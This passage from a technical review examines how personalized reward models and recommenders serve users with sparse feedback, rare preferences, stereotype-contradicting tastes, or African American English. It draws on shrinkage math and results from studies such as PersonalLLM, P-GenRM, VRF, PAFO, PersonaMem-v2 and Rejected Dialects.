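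For the 18 players, Efron and Morris found that shrinkage could at worst give one player an expected error 4.6 times that of the player's own average, and this figure grows roughly in proportion to the number of people. The worst case arises when one person differs from the rest, who are all alike, because the others make the real spread between people look small. In a service with millions of users, one unusual user has almost no effect on the estimated spread, so the error from shrinkage keeps growing with that user's distance from the default.

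### Limited translation

Efron and Morris had already proposed a remedy in *Limiting the Risk of Bayes and Empirical Bayes Estimators* (1971). Their limited translation estimator uses the shrunken estimate but keeps it within a fixed number of standard errors of the person's own average. In the baseball example, one version of this cap reduced the worst-case error from 4.6 to 1.52 times the error of the player's own average, while keeping 80% of the total benefit of shrinkage.

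The two statisticians had deliberately included Roberto Clemente, whom they knew from other years to be an exceptional hitter. He began the season at .400 and hit .346 over the rest of it. Full shrinkage predicted .290, and the capped version predicted .351. But the cap worsened the prediction for Thurman Munson, who began at .178 and then hit .316. Full shrinkage predicted .244 for him, and the capped version only .218. Munson's start was bad luck, so it was right to discount his record. After 45 attempts, the numbers alone can't show whether an extreme record reflects ability or luck. The statisticians had outside knowledge about Clemente, and an assistant may have similar knowledge about a user who has written "keep it short" in a profile.

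The cap has a large effect on Ben's estimate. A single answer from an average user in that example has a standard deviation of 0.6, so the mean of five answers has a standard error of about 0.27. With a cap of one standard error, Ben's estimate after five comparisons is −0.73 instead of +0.44, and he gets short answers.

The capped estimate can be wrong for ordinary users who happen to answer out of character. Someone who picks the long answer 90% of the time has a one in ten chance of picking the short one first, and the capped estimate would then have the wrong sign. After five comparisons, the sign would be wrong only if at least four of the five picks were short, which would happen to fewer than one such user in 2,000. So it would make sense to apply the cap only after the first few comparisons. But this risk is for a single preference, and if a system estimated a hundred independent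 preferences per user this way, about one ordinary user in twenty would have the wrong sign on at least one.

### Borrowing from similar users

Shrinkage towards everyone's average is crude when the system could learn from people who resemble the user. Dong and colleagues tested several ways of learning from similar people, using new simulated users from PersonalLLM who supplied 30, 100 or 300 comparisons. The table gives the accuracy of each method.

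| Method | 30 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model without personalization | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Model of the most similar existing user | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Shared model with further training on the new user | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| GPO | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

A separate model trained on the new user's full dataset reached 0.85, which Dong and colleagues treat as the upper bound. GPO matched it with 100 comparisons and came close with 30. Copying the most similar user was hardly better than ignoring personal tastes. The dataset contained only eight users, so the most similar one may not have been very similar. A service with a million users would have closer matches, but it would need enough comparisons from the new user to recognize them.

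GPO succeeded with simulated users who were perfectly consistent, and 30 comparisons is more than most real people supply. On P-SOUPS, where users' preferences are opposed, GPO's accuracy stayed between 49% and 51% however much training data it had. Its accuracy on PersonalLLM was also uneven, falling below 50% for two of the eight existing users tested. The new-user results are averages, so we can't tell from them whether an unusual new user did as well as the others.

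Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, supplemented the user's own history with information from similar users. P-GenRM is a language model that writes a description of the user and a list of scoring criteria, then scores each response against them. It also sorts users into 50 clusters and can score a response as the user's nearest neighbours would. On a filtered version of PRISM, the researchers varied how many scores were based on the user's own history and how many on similar users.

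| Scores from the user's own history | Scores from similar users | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 65.3% |
| 16 | 0 | 66.7% |
| 16 | 8 | 68.1% |
| 16 | 16 | 64.6% |
| 0 | 8 | 57.7% |

Eight neighbours added 1.4 points when combined with the user's own history, but were a poor substitute for it. Using sixteen neighbours hurt performance, presumably because the additional ones resembled the user less. The way P-GenRM combines the two sources may also be part of the problem. It averages the user's own scores and the neighbours' scores separately, then adds the two averages, so the neighbours count for half of the total however many comparisons the user has given. The shrinkage formula would reduce the neighbours' share as the user's history grew.

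Zhang and colleagues also tested P-GenRM on new users with sparse histories by having it rank responses from six language models. Its average rank correlation with the reference ranking was 0.638, against 0.619 for a much larger general-purpose model. That lead is very small, equivalent to swapping two adjacent items in just one of the three subject areas averaged, since each such swap in a ranking of six changes the correlation by 0.057. The reference ranking was also based on scores from three other AI models.

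### Models that track their own uncertainty

A system could also record how much it knows about each user. In VRF, the model by Lee and colleagues, a network turns each of the user's comparisons into an estimate μᵢ with a variance σᵢ², and the model combines them as

μᵤ = Σ(μᵢ/σᵢ²) / Σ(1/σᵢ²) and σᵤ² = 1 / Σ(1/σᵢ²).

Clearer comparisons get more weight, and the user's variance falls as comparisons accumulate. In an example from PRISM, the estimate for a user with three comparisons was far less certain than for one with 19, although both had consistent tastes. But the second formula doesn't account for whether the separate estimates agree, so a user whose comparisons point in opposite directions gets a high variance only if the network rates the individual comparisons as ambiguous.

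VRF then gives the user weights on a set of shared basis rewards, much as LoRe does. If the weights are spread over basis rewards that disagree about two responses, the prediction moves towards 50%. In place of the expected reward difference μ, the model uses

μ / √(1 + πσ²/8),

where σ² measures the disagreement. In the earlier vaccine example, the two basis rewards favour opposite answers by 2 points each, and Anna's weights are 0.9 and 0.1. This gives μ = 1.6 and σ² = 1.44, and her predicted chance of preferring the long answer falls from 83% to 78%.

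This adjustment never changes which response scores higher. A wrong prediction for an unusual user stays wrong and only becomes less extreme. That can still be useful if the assistant acts on the lower confidence, for example by asking the user or offering both versions. During training, the same division also reduces the influence of comparisons from users with spread-out weights, so users who are hard for the model to place contribute less to the basis rewards it learns.

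The probabilities do become more trustworthy. On PRISM, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies was 2.7 percentage points for VRF, against 8.4 for a single shared model. VRF was also more accurate than the earlier methods for new users. These are the percentages of correct predictions on PersonalLLM, at the setting with the most varied users:

| Model | Existing users | New users |
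|---|---|---|
| Single shared model | 90.3 | 90.5 |
| VPL | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| LoRe | 89.4 | 88.6 |
| PReF (Shenfeld and colleagues) | 94.4 | 81.1 |
| VRF | 95.6 | 95.1 |

PReF did much better than the shared model for existing users but much worse for new users, so an audit of existing users alone would overrate it. VPL and LoRe did worse than the shared model for both groups.

VRF's advantage was smaller on PRISM, where it predicted 61.6% of new users' choices and the shared model predicted 60.2%. Its lead over the next-best personalized method was largest, at 1.9 points, when the new user had given only one comparison. One comparison contains so little information about a person that much of this lead may come from better shared parameters. A test with other users' comparisons could show whether it does.

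### Whether active users get better service

For years, researchers have compared how well recommender systems serve active and inactive users, and their results conflict. Li, Chen and colleagues split Amazon customers into the most active 5% and the rest. All four algorithms they tried gave the active group much better recommendations. Because the less active group makes up 95% of customers, poor recommendations for them also lower the average quality.

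Part of that gap could come from how it was measured. F1, one of their two measures, combines the share of the ten recommended items that were correct with the share of the customer's held-out items that appeared in the list. A customer with one held-out item can score at most 0.18, because at least nine of the ten recommendations must be wrong, while a customer with ten held-out items can score 1. If active customers had more held-out items, they would score higher even with equally good recommendations. Per-user accuracy on comparisons doesn't have this problem.

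To reduce the gap, Li, Chen and colleagues re-ranked the recommendations to maximize their total score while keeping the difference between the groups within a limit. They report a smaller gap and better recommendations overall. Rahmani, Dehghan and colleagues (2022), in *Experiments on Generalizability of User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems*, repeated the study on eight datasets with six algorithms. They list the original method among those that assume the true relevance of each item is known during re-ranking. A live system doesn't have this information, and they used estimates instead. With estimates, the benefit depended heavily on the dataset and on how they defined the advantaged group.

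Rahmani and colleagues' counts help explain why the definition of the advantaged group matters. On MovieLens, a set of film ratings, the most active 5% of users had about 270 items each, and the others had 63. On Last.fm, a music service, the figures were 27 and 24, so "active" and "inactive" users had almost the same amount of data. Rahmani and colleagues also tried defining the advantaged group as the fifth of users with the largest number of popular items in their histories. This mixes up activity and taste, since someone with a very long history can qualify even if most of it is obscure.

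In *Do Loyal Users Enjoy Better Recommendations?*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that less active users generally got better recommendations than more active ones. They tested five algorithms on four datasets, each covering ten years, and measured how often the next item a user chose was among the top ten recommendations. On three datasets, all five algorithms did better for the half of users with fewer interactions. On the fourth, Amazon electronics, the two algorithms that consider the order of a user's interactions did better for the more active half.

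This result doesn't show that new users are well served, because the researchers removed the least active users from three of the datasets, and MovieLens includes only people with at least 20 ratings. But plentiful data can't be the only reason for the pattern, because the less active half of Amazon music users averaged 4.7 interactions in the training data and still got better recommendations than the more active half.

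Ji and colleagues think this happens because users with long histories have often been around for years, and their early choices may no longer reflect what they like. All five algorithms did better for users who had been active shortly before the test. In the Amazon music data, the more recently active half of users had last been active an average of 1.7 days before the test, compared with 448 days for the other half.

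The amount of feedback and its age can therefore have opposite effects. An audit that groups users only by number of comparisons may miss both, so it should also group them by support rate. If most users with few comparisons have common tastes, the default serves them well, and the group's average can hide people in Ben's position.

The shrinkage formula gives old and new comparisons the same weight. An operator could halve each comparison's weight every year, so that 40 comparisons from three years ago count as five. This would help a user whose tastes have changed. But if Ben's tastes haven't changed, his estimate would go from −0.40 back to +0.44, and he would get long answers again because he had been away.

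## Users whose preferences are rare

Shrinkage matters less as a user gives more feedback. In the earlier example, Ben starts getting short answers after his 17th comparison, because the formula estimates his taste from only his own record and the population mean. But most personalized reward models also rely on parameters that all users share, and one person's feedback hardly changes them. If few other people want what Ben wants, the shared parameters may represent his preferences badly even after he has given hundreds of comparisons.

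Rare preferences and scarce feedback often occur together, so it is hard to tell which one causes a user's low accuracy. An auditor can separate them by cutting every user's training record to the same number of comparisons and checking whether accuracy still depends on support rate. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, the training records are already the same size by design, with each simulated user having 20 comparisons for training and another 20 for testing.

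### Equal feedback, unequal accuracy

Zhao and colleagues measured how well earlier methods serve minority users, as a baseline for PAFO, their own training method. On PersonalLLM, they defined the minority as the 15 users out of 100 with the lowest support rates. On DSP, the minority is the 75 users out of 500 whose favourite style is one of three that are each preferred by only 5% of users. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

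| Model | PersonalLLM minority | PersonalLLM majority | DSP minority | DSP majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 56.67 | 87.88 | 31.47 | 78.76 |
| VPL | 50.33 | 86.71 | 30.91 | 77.18 |
| GPO | 34.00 | 88.82 | 33.73 | 78.22 |
| P-RLHF | 70.33 | 89.29 | 69.67 | 78.40 |

P-RLHF helped minority users far more than majority users. On PersonalLLM, accuracy rose by 13.7 points for the minority and 1.4 for the majority. On DSP, it more than doubled for the minority and barely changed for the majority. This makes sense because a model without personalization already gives most people roughly what they want. But even with P-RLHF, accuracy for the minority was still 19 points lower than for the majority on PersonalLLM and 9 points lower on DSP.

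GPO lowered accuracy for the PersonalLLM minority by 22.7 points. Across all users, accuracy was 80.6% with GPO and 83.2% without personalization, so an operator who looked only at the average would see a loss of 2.6 points and miss the much larger loss in the minority.

Many of the minority scores are well below the 50% that random guessing would give. A calculation for DSP shows why. Each test comparison pairs the user's favourite style with one of the other four, picked at random. Suppose a model without personalization has learned exactly how popular the styles are, and ranks academic first, business second and the three rare styles last. It is then right every time for users who prefer the academic style, and three times in four for those who prefer business. For users who prefer a rare style, it is always wrong when the alternative is academic or business and right half the time, on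 average, when the alternative is another rare style, so its accuracy is 25%.

The model without personalization scored 31%, close to this figure, and so did VPL and GPO. Those two methods had apparently learned very little about individual users on DSP. In an audit, accuracy far below 50% therefore means that the model is applying preferences that are wrong for the user, which is a different problem from having learned nothing.

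The PersonalLLM minority contributed only 300 test comparisons, so its accuracy has a standard error of about 2.6 points. The improvement from P-RLHF is still too large to be chance, but how far it generalizes to other minority users is less clear. Zhao and colleagues gave the users so little variety that each one is nearly a copy of one of the ten underlying reward models, and the 15 minority users are probably near-copies of just two or three of those models.

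"Rare" also means different things in the two datasets. In PersonalLLM, each reward model has about ten copies among the 100 users, so minority users have about as many like-minded users as anyone else. Their support rate is low because their reward model's judgments differ from those of the others. In DSP, the minority is small, with 25 users for each rare style and 300 for the academic one. P-RLHF left a gap on both datasets.

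Zhao and colleagues estimated the best achievable accuracy for the minority by continuing to train the P-RLHF model on the minority's comparisons alone. Minority accuracy rose to 86.67% on PersonalLLM and 82.73% on DSP, while majority accuracy fell to 74.47% and 49.41%. This suggests that minority preferences aren't simply harder to learn, since the same network could learn them from comparisons already in its training data.

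But much of that improvement may have come from a better default for the group. A model that ranked all three rare styles above the two popular ones, with no other information about the user, would correctly predict 75% of the minority's comparisons on DSP. It would get every comparison between a rare and a popular style right, and half of the others. P-RLHF scored only 70%, even though it had an embedding for each user.

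### A minority user with plenty of data

Dong and colleagues define a minority user as someone who agrees with the majority vote on fewer than half of the comparisons. Someone who answered at random would agree about half the time, so only users who systematically oppose the majority fall clearly below this strict threshold. The definition excludes a user who agrees 55% of the time, even though the majority's preferences would also serve that user badly.

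Only one user in the three datasets meets the definition, a simulated PersonalLLM user who agreed with the majority 33% of the time. Each P-SOUPS user agreed with the majority 51% to 59% of the time, even though that dataset contains opposed pairs of preferences. The five real people who judged Reddit summaries agreed with the majority 81% to 87% of the time.

The table compares the minority user's accuracy with the average for the other seven PersonalLLM users.

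| Model | Minority user | Other seven |
|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Shared model without personalization | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| Shared model with the user's ID in the prompt | 0.36 | 0.79 |
| Shared model with user embeddings | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Separate model for each user | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| GPO | 0.81 | 0.71 |

Training an ordinary reward model on everyone's comparisons improved it for most users but made it slightly worse for the minority user. Adding the user's ID to the prompt made almost no difference. User embeddings, the idea behind P-RLHF, helped the minority user a lot, but a separate model helped more.

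The last comparison is the most useful one for an operator. The shared model with embeddings averaged 0.84 over all eight users, and the separate models averaged 0.81. The shared model did better for six of the seven majority users, presumably because data from each helped it predict the others' preferences, but it scored 14 points lower than the separate model for the minority user. Lack of data can't explain that gap, since the separate model was trained only on the minority user's own comparisons.

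GPO was the best method for this user, although it was the worst for the PersonalLLM minority in the PAFO experiments. The two studies used it under very different conditions. Zhao and colleagues had 100 users with 20 training comparisons each, while Dong and colleagues had eight users with far more data. GPO scored below 50% for two of Dong and colleagues' users, both in the majority, so an operator who wants to use it should check every group, not just the one that seems most at risk.

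VPL is missing from the table because its reported accuracy matched the shared model's to two decimal places for all eight users. Its personal variable may have had no effect on its predictions, which Kim and Kim found can happen. But two separately trained models would normally differ a little by chance, so the published numbers may also contain an error.

All of this evidence about minority protection comes from one simulated user, a reward model that disagrees with seven others. It shows that sharing parameters can harm an unusual user who has plenty of data, but not how often this happens to real people. Perhaps few people disagree with the majority on two thirds of all comparisons. Many more probably disagree on one subject and agree on the rest, but neither study tested such users.

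### How other people's data gets in the way

Research on recommender systems studies real users and offers some explanations for mainstream bias, the problem that people with common tastes get better recommendations than people with niche ones. In *Countering Mainstream Bias via End-to-End Adaptive Local Learning* (2024), Pan, Zhu and colleagues scored each user by their average similarity to all other users, then used the scores to divide users into five equal groups. They measured recommendation quality with NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the items a user actually liked appear near the top of the list.

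A standard recommender scored 0.455 for the most mainstream fifth of MovieLens users and 0.235 for the least mainstream fifth. The relative gap was about as large on Yelp reviews (0.136 against 0.069) and smaller on Amazon's CDs and vinyl (0.160 against 0.110).

These gaps probably reflect scarce data as well as rare preferences. The similarity measure divides the number of items two users have in common by the number that at least one of them has. MovieLens users in this study have about 165 films each, so someone with 20 films can have a similarity of at most 20/165, or 0.12, with a typical user, even if that user has seen and liked all 20. People with short histories therefore tend to count as niche whatever they like. *Metric Optimization and Mainstream Bias Mitigation in Recommender Systems* (Li, 2023) also treats less active users as non-mainstream, along with those who have different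 tastes. To isolate rarity, an auditor needs a measure that doesn't depend on how much data a user has, such as the share of other users who agree with that user's choices.

The recommender studies are more useful for understanding how the harm arises. A recommender infers what it doesn't know about a user from people with similar histories. As Li, Urbano and Hanjalic (2021) explain in *Leave No User Behind*, a user with unusual tastes has no close matches, so the system relies on people who aren't similar enough. Niche users also have little influence on the features the system uses to describe people and items, because the majority's many consistent choices dominate training. The system therefore describes niche users with features it learned for distinguishing mainstream users from each other.

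Pan and colleagues add a third cause, the length of training. They tracked the quality of each group's recommendations during training and found that it peaked after about 60 epochs (passes through all the data) for the most mainstream users and nearly 300 for the least mainstream. Developers often stop training when average accuracy stops improving. If mainstream users dominate that average, training ends long before the model has learned what it could about the others. If training continues, the model may start to overfit the mainstream users, memorizing details of their data that don't help predict new choices.

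A further experiment suggests that the difference in timing explains less of the gap than the influence of dissimilar users does. Pan and colleagues replaced the single model with 100 models of the same size, called experts, and gave each user a mixture that favoured the experts with the best predictions for that user. This limits how much one kind of user can interfere with another. They then varied the weights on users' errors during training so that all groups would finish learning at about the same time.

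| Model on MovieLens | Least mainstream fifth | Most mainstream fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.235 | 0.455 |
| Experts, mixed by how well they predict the user | 0.271 | 0.459 |
| The same, with adjusted timing | 0.275 | 0.473 |

For the least mainstream users, more than 90% of the improvement came from the experts. Adjusting the timing mostly helped mainstream users. Extra capacity doesn't fully explain the benefit of the experts, because an ordinary learned rule for mixing them reached only 0.251 for the least mainstream fifth of users. How the system assigns experts to users also matters, and a rule learned from everyone's data works well mostly for the majority.

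When training stops could still matter for reward models. Zhao and colleagues trained theirs for two epochs on PersonalLLM and one on DSP. These counts aren't comparable with Pan and colleagues' 300 epochs, because a reward model starts from a pretrained language model and needs far fewer. But some of the remaining gap could exist because training stopped too early for minority users. Plotting each group's held-out accuracy during training would test this with little extra compute.

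Li, Urbano and Hanjalic tried to stop the majority from determining how a recommender describes every user. Their recommender predicts star ratings from users' written reviews. They also trained it to reconstruct each user's reviews from its compact description of that user, so the description has to keep individual details even if they don't help predict ratings for most people.

The three researchers sorted users by how badly the original system had predicted their ratings. On all three datasets, predictions got slightly better for the middle 80% and slightly worse for the worst-served 10%. On Amazon's instant videos, for example, the typical error fell by about 0.026 stars for the middle groups and rose by 0.031 for the worst-served. The researchers call this collateral damage to users who are hard to satisfy anyway, but the method failed by the standard of helping those who are worst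 off.

It isn't clear that the worst-served users had rare tastes, because the researchers identified non-mainstream users by the size of the prediction errors. Someone who rates films erratically would land in the same group as someone with consistent but unusual preferences. Li's thesis recommends using prediction accuracy to measure how mainstream a user is, which has the same drawback and guarantees that non-mainstream users will appear underserved. To find out whether rare preferences lead to low accuracy, an auditor has to define non-mainstream users by what they prefer.

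Mainstream bias can also get worse over time. Li points out that poorly served users may stop using the system. If the operator then retrains it without new data from them, the system will have even less information about people with similar tastes who stayed or who join later.

### Groups of real chatbot users

The best evidence that a personalized reward model can serve different kinds of real people about equally well comes from P-GenRM, which writes a description of a user before scoring responses. Zhang and colleagues used these descriptions to sort PRISM data into groups of 18 to 930 samples. Accuracy ranged from 58.1% to 75.1% across groups but didn't depend much on group size. Average accuracy was 65.32% when every sample counted equally and 65.21% when every group counted equally.

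Chance could produce the range of 17 points. The standard deviation across groups was 4.0 points, and sampling error alone would give at least 4.3 points for groups of these sizes if every group had the same true accuracy. So there is no sign that P-GenRM was really better for some groups than for others.

An ordinary reward model did less well on this test. Zhang and colleagues trained one from a 70-billion-parameter language model, and it was right for 63.4% of samples but averaged 60.6% across groups. The 2.8-point difference suggests that the model was less accurate for the smaller groups, though the difference is much smaller than the gaps in the simulated data.

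These groups don't correspond to support rates, however. A group can be small because its members talk about an unusual subject, even if they want the same clear and accurate answers as everyone else. P-GenRM also generated the descriptions that determined the groups. If it described someone with rare preferences as an ordinary user, that person would end up in a large group and have little effect on its average. The result is encouraging for small groups, but it is weak evidence about people who disagree with the majority.

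Testing that directly would require real people who judged the same responses, as in part of Community Alignment. A researcher could calculate how often each user sides with the minority across many prompts and compare that rate with the model's accuracy for that user on other prompts. On that dataset, RBD's personal terms made no difference on average, so a user with rare preferences would probably get little more than the population default.

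### Preferences that contradict a stereotype

A preference can be common in the population and still be unexpected for a particular person. This matters most for assistants that infer what users want from past conversations, because the language model already associates certain preferences with people of a certain age, nationality or profession, and the user in effect gets a default for people like them.

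*PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,000 fictional users. Each has a long history of conversations with a chatbot, and most preferences come up only in passing. For example, a user might ask for help with an email that mentions a favourite food. The model then has to choose among four reasonable answers to a later request, only one of which suits that user. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

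Some of the preferences fit a stereotype of the user, some contradict it and some are neutral. *SubtleMemory* (2026) reproduces the list for one persona, who celebrates Nigerian holidays and loves spicy jollof rice. The preferences that supposedly contradict the stereotype include Nordic noir detective series and Scandinavian-inspired home design. Reading science fiction counts as neutral. Millions of people enjoy Nordic noir, so the preference isn't rare, but a model given only the user's background would be unlikely to predict it.

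Jiang and colleagues averaged the results of six OpenAI models, including three versions of GPT-5.

| Type of preference | Accuracy | Points above guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the stereotype | 48.9% | 23.9 |
| Neutral | 41.6% | 16.6 |
| Contradicts the stereotype | 33.0% | 8.0 |

The models' margin over guessing was three times as large for preferences that fit the stereotype as for those that contradict it. The conversation history contained the evidence in both cases, and the evidence was usable. A much smaller model that Jiang and colleagues trained for this task scored 55% across all preference types, compared with 46% for GPT-5-Chat. The six models did not do noticeably better when the researchers removed irrelevant conversations, so the main difficulty wasn't finding the evidence in a long text.

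Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models rely on general expectations about people. This could happen in two ways. A model may pick up the remark about Nordic noir but give it too little weight because it seems out of character. Or it may miss remarks about stereotypical and unusual preferences equally often, then guess the jollof rice correctly from the user's background. The researchers removed questions that a model could answer without any history, but the rest of the history can still reveal a user's nationality. To tell these explanations apart, one could delete only the passage that reveals the preference and ask the question again. If accuracy on the stereotypical preferences stayed high, the model had been guessing.

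GPT-5 generated the users, their conversations and the labels. It labeled preferences as stereotypical or not by trying to infer the persona from the preference alone, so the labels reflect its own stereotypes. That is reasonable for testing whether language models rely on such stereotypes, but the gap may be larger or smaller for real people, whose preferences weren't chosen to confirm or contradict their background.

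Newer models also struggle with preferences that users mention only in passing. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, used 1,000 preferences from PersonaMem-v2 to test whether a model could recall a preference when asked directly and whether it acted on that preference in a relevant task. With the original conversations, Claude 4.6 Sonnet recalled 49% of the preferences and acted on 43%. Gemini 3.1 Flash recalled 56% and acted on 38%.

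Both models recalled a preference more than 99% of the time when the user had stated it outright. This suggests that people with unexpected tastes can help themselves a good deal by stating them. But even Claude, the best system at using what it remembered, acted on only about two thirds of the preferences it could recall. Feng and colleagues found that models were especially bad at using preferences about health and therapy, where mistakes can do the most harm. These overall scores don't show whether the gap between expected and unexpected preferences has narrowed.

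Better memory might narrow the gap for users with rare preferences. In *HabitusMem*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to turn a user's history into a list of beliefs about that user, each with its evidence, the situations it applies to and whether it is still current. Assistants did better on PersonaMem-v2 with this list than with other memory systems. If an assistant can see that a user has asked about four Nordic noir series, it has less reason to guess the user's tastes from their nationality. But the paper's main results break accuracy down by type of task, such as email or translation, which doesn't show whether users with unexpected preferences benefited. An auditor could test this by asking the model to guess each preference from the user's profile alone, then reporting accuracy separately for the preferences it guessed wrong.

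## Users who write in a minority dialect

A user with common tastes and a long record can still get poor personalization if the system misreads what they write. Most research on this problem is about African American English (AAE), which some researchers call African American Language. AAE has its own consistent grammar, with constructions such as "ain't nobody" and "he be working", and more than 30 million people speak it, according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026). Studies usually compare it with standard American English, the variety that schools and employers in the United States expect.

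More feedback may not fix a misreading, because the system can misread the new feedback in the same way. Suppose Ben, who always wants short answers, tells the system so in written remarks, and the system takes a share q of them to mean the opposite. His own mean then tends towards −(1 − 2q) instead of −1. With the earlier default of +0.8 and k = 20, his estimate reaches zero after

n = 16 / (1 − 2q)

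remarks. That is 16 remarks if the system reads him correctly and 40 if it gets three in ten wrong. If it gets half or more of them wrong, the estimate never turns negative, however much he writes.

A click on the better of two responses means the same thing in every dialect, so comparisons are less likely to be misinterpreted than written comments. Dialect can still affect personalization, though, because the reward model also takes the prompt as input, and a system with memory processes the whole conversation.

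### From the message to the stored profile

The first step is tokenization, which cuts text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. In an example from *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026), "building" can be a single piece, while "buildin'" becomes three. On average, tweets in African American English (AAE) needed 0.07 more pieces per word than their standard English versions. This makes the text slightly longer, but the pieces still spell out the same words. The number of pieces is also a poor guide to difficulty. Rule-generated Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer pieces than standard English, yet language models predicted them less well than AAE.

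The model then turns the pieces into lists of numbers representing the text. These numbers seem to preserve most of the meaning. On a scale where 1 means identical, an embedding model gave AAE tweets and their standard versions an average similarity of 0.92, against 0.41 for unrelated texts. The numbers also preserve information about dialect. Yang trained a simple classifier to identify the dialect of a question from a language model's internal numbers, and it was right at least 99% of the time for all nine models tested. Low-rank designs such as LoRe apply each user's weights to numbers of this kind, so those weights could respond to dialect as well as content.

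A misreading can become permanent when it is stored in a user's profile. For one of its training sets, *Personalized RewardBench* used a language model to summarize each user's history as a short persona, which an encoder converted into numbers for the reward model. If the language model summarizes a complaint as praise, a reward model that receives only the summary can't correct the error.

Sentiment labels give some idea of how often that might happen. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* used 17,479 tweets from accounts that an earlier project had linked to African American users. Google's Gemini translated each tweet into standard English and then back into African American English (AAE), and six open models labelled all three versions positive, negative or neutral. The second AAE version helps show whether a label changed because of the dialect or only because of the rewording.

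The right-hand column below comes from the paper. The middle column is an estimate, the share of tweets with three matching labels divided by the paper's measure of agreement among tweets whose two AAE versions matched. It is approximate because that measure covers a smaller set of tweets.

| Model | Same label for both AAE versions | Same label for AAE and standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 97% | 85% |
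| Phi-3 | 96% | 78% |
| Phi-4 | 95% | 81% |
| Mistral Small | 92% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 | 53% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 52% | 49% |

The first four models mostly gave the same label when the wording changed within AAE, and changed it more often when the dialect changed. The last two had the lowest agreement across dialects, but their labels changed almost as often within AAE. Their low scores are therefore weak evidence of a dialect effect, because these two models are unreliable at this task in general.

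### Reward models on translated and human-written text

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models that were not personalized. They took 1,843 items from RewardBench, a standard test set in which each item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one. They then used rules to translate all three texts into African American English, first changing the grammar and then the spelling to reflect pronunciation.

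All 17 models picked the better response less often after translation. The drop averaged 4 percentage points and was statistically significant for 12 models. One model scored a refusal higher than a response containing a PIN when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but reversed that ranking when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?".

A four-point loss for AAE speakers would be large for this field. It would outweigh the gain Cai and colleagues found on PRISM, where their best personalized model beat a single shared model by only about one point.

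But the size of the drop depends on how realistic the translations are. In earlier tests of the spelling rules, AAE speakers rated the output 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. A dialect classifier also rated the translated RewardBench responses, unlike real AAE, as much closer to white than to African American usage. A long, formal chatbot answer with a few respelled words isn't much like anything people write, so the models may have been reacting partly to the strange text. Mire and colleagues also assumed that the better response remained better after translation.

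They then compared scores for 2,365 human-written pairs, mostly tweets, each with an AAE and a standard version. Six models scored the standard versions significantly higher, nine scored the AAE versions higher, and two showed no significant difference. On the translated responses, all 17 had favoured standard English. But the human-written texts weren't replies to anything, so the researchers had to score them with an empty prompt, which is not how these models normally work. The translated texts were realistic responses, but their AAE was doubtful.

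Another test varied the dialect of the prompt and the response separately. After an AAE prompt, every model scored standard English responses higher than AAE ones, by 0.57 standard deviations on average. After a standard English prompt, the gap was 0.62. The user's dialect made little difference to the gap, and a chatbot trained on these scores would learn to answer everyone in standard English.

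Mire and colleagues suggest that the accuracy drop comes partly from a lack of AAE in the training data. The classifier found very little AAE in the public preference datasets behind these models. That would be a reason to collect more comparisons from AAE speakers as a group, even if more feedback from one speaker doesn't help that person.

### What persists in newer models

Yang tested more recent language models on 1,200 reasoning questions that AAE speakers had rewritten in AAE. All eight models scored 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points lower on the AAE versions than on the standard ones, whether or not they were told to reason step by step. With that instruction, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 91.1% of the standard versions and 88.0% of the AAE versions correctly.

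In a test of nine smaller models, African American English lowered accuracy by about 3 points, while random typing errors and translation into other languages lowered it by at most 1.2 points, so unfamiliar spelling alone probably doesn't explain the drop.

To test whether tokenization caused the accuracy gap, Yang made the same nine models read the questions one character at a time. If the way the tokenizer splits AAE words were the cause, the gap should have shrunk. It shrank for four models and grew for five, with no significant change overall. But all nine had been trained on ordinary tokens, and uneven tokenization during training could have shaped their parameters, so the experiment rules out the tokenizer as the cause only at the time of use. An operator who replaced the tokenizer of a finished model shouldn't expect the gap to close.

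Yang also compared gradients, which show how training on a text would change each of a model's parameters. If two texts have similar gradients, learning from one should help with the other. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the average similarity was 0.35 for the same question in two dialects and 0.57 for two unrelated questions in standard English. A standard English question with 15% of its characters deleted had a similarity of 0.36 to the original.

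Yang's conclusion that AAE is harder for models to learn from than unrelated standard text may be too strong. These gradients come from predicting the next piece of text, which depends heavily on spelling and grammar, and any two standard English questions share those whatever their topics. The similarity was also almost the same whether or not a model answered both versions correctly, so it doesn't explain the accuracy gap. The result does suggest that updates to shared parameters from standard English users could carry over poorly to AAE speakers, though Yang trained no models to test this.

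### Scores that change with the topic

Yang's tests of ten reward models suggest that the effect of AAE on scores varies by topic, so an operator could not correct for it with a single adjustment. Each model scored the correct answer to a question twice, once after the standard English version of the question and once after the AAE version. On programming questions, the score was higher after standard English, by 0.43 on average. On logic and planning questions, it was higher after AAE, by 0.08 and 0.14, and on mathematics there was no significant difference. Averaged over all four topics, the gap was less than 0.1, so an auditor who looked only at the average would miss the effect on programming.

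Whether a reward model favoured standard English or African American English (AAE) also depended on how developers had built it. Two reward models from the Allen Institute for AI started from different versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The one built on the raw version favoured standard English by 0.41, and the one built on the version trained to follow instructions favoured AAE by 0.19.

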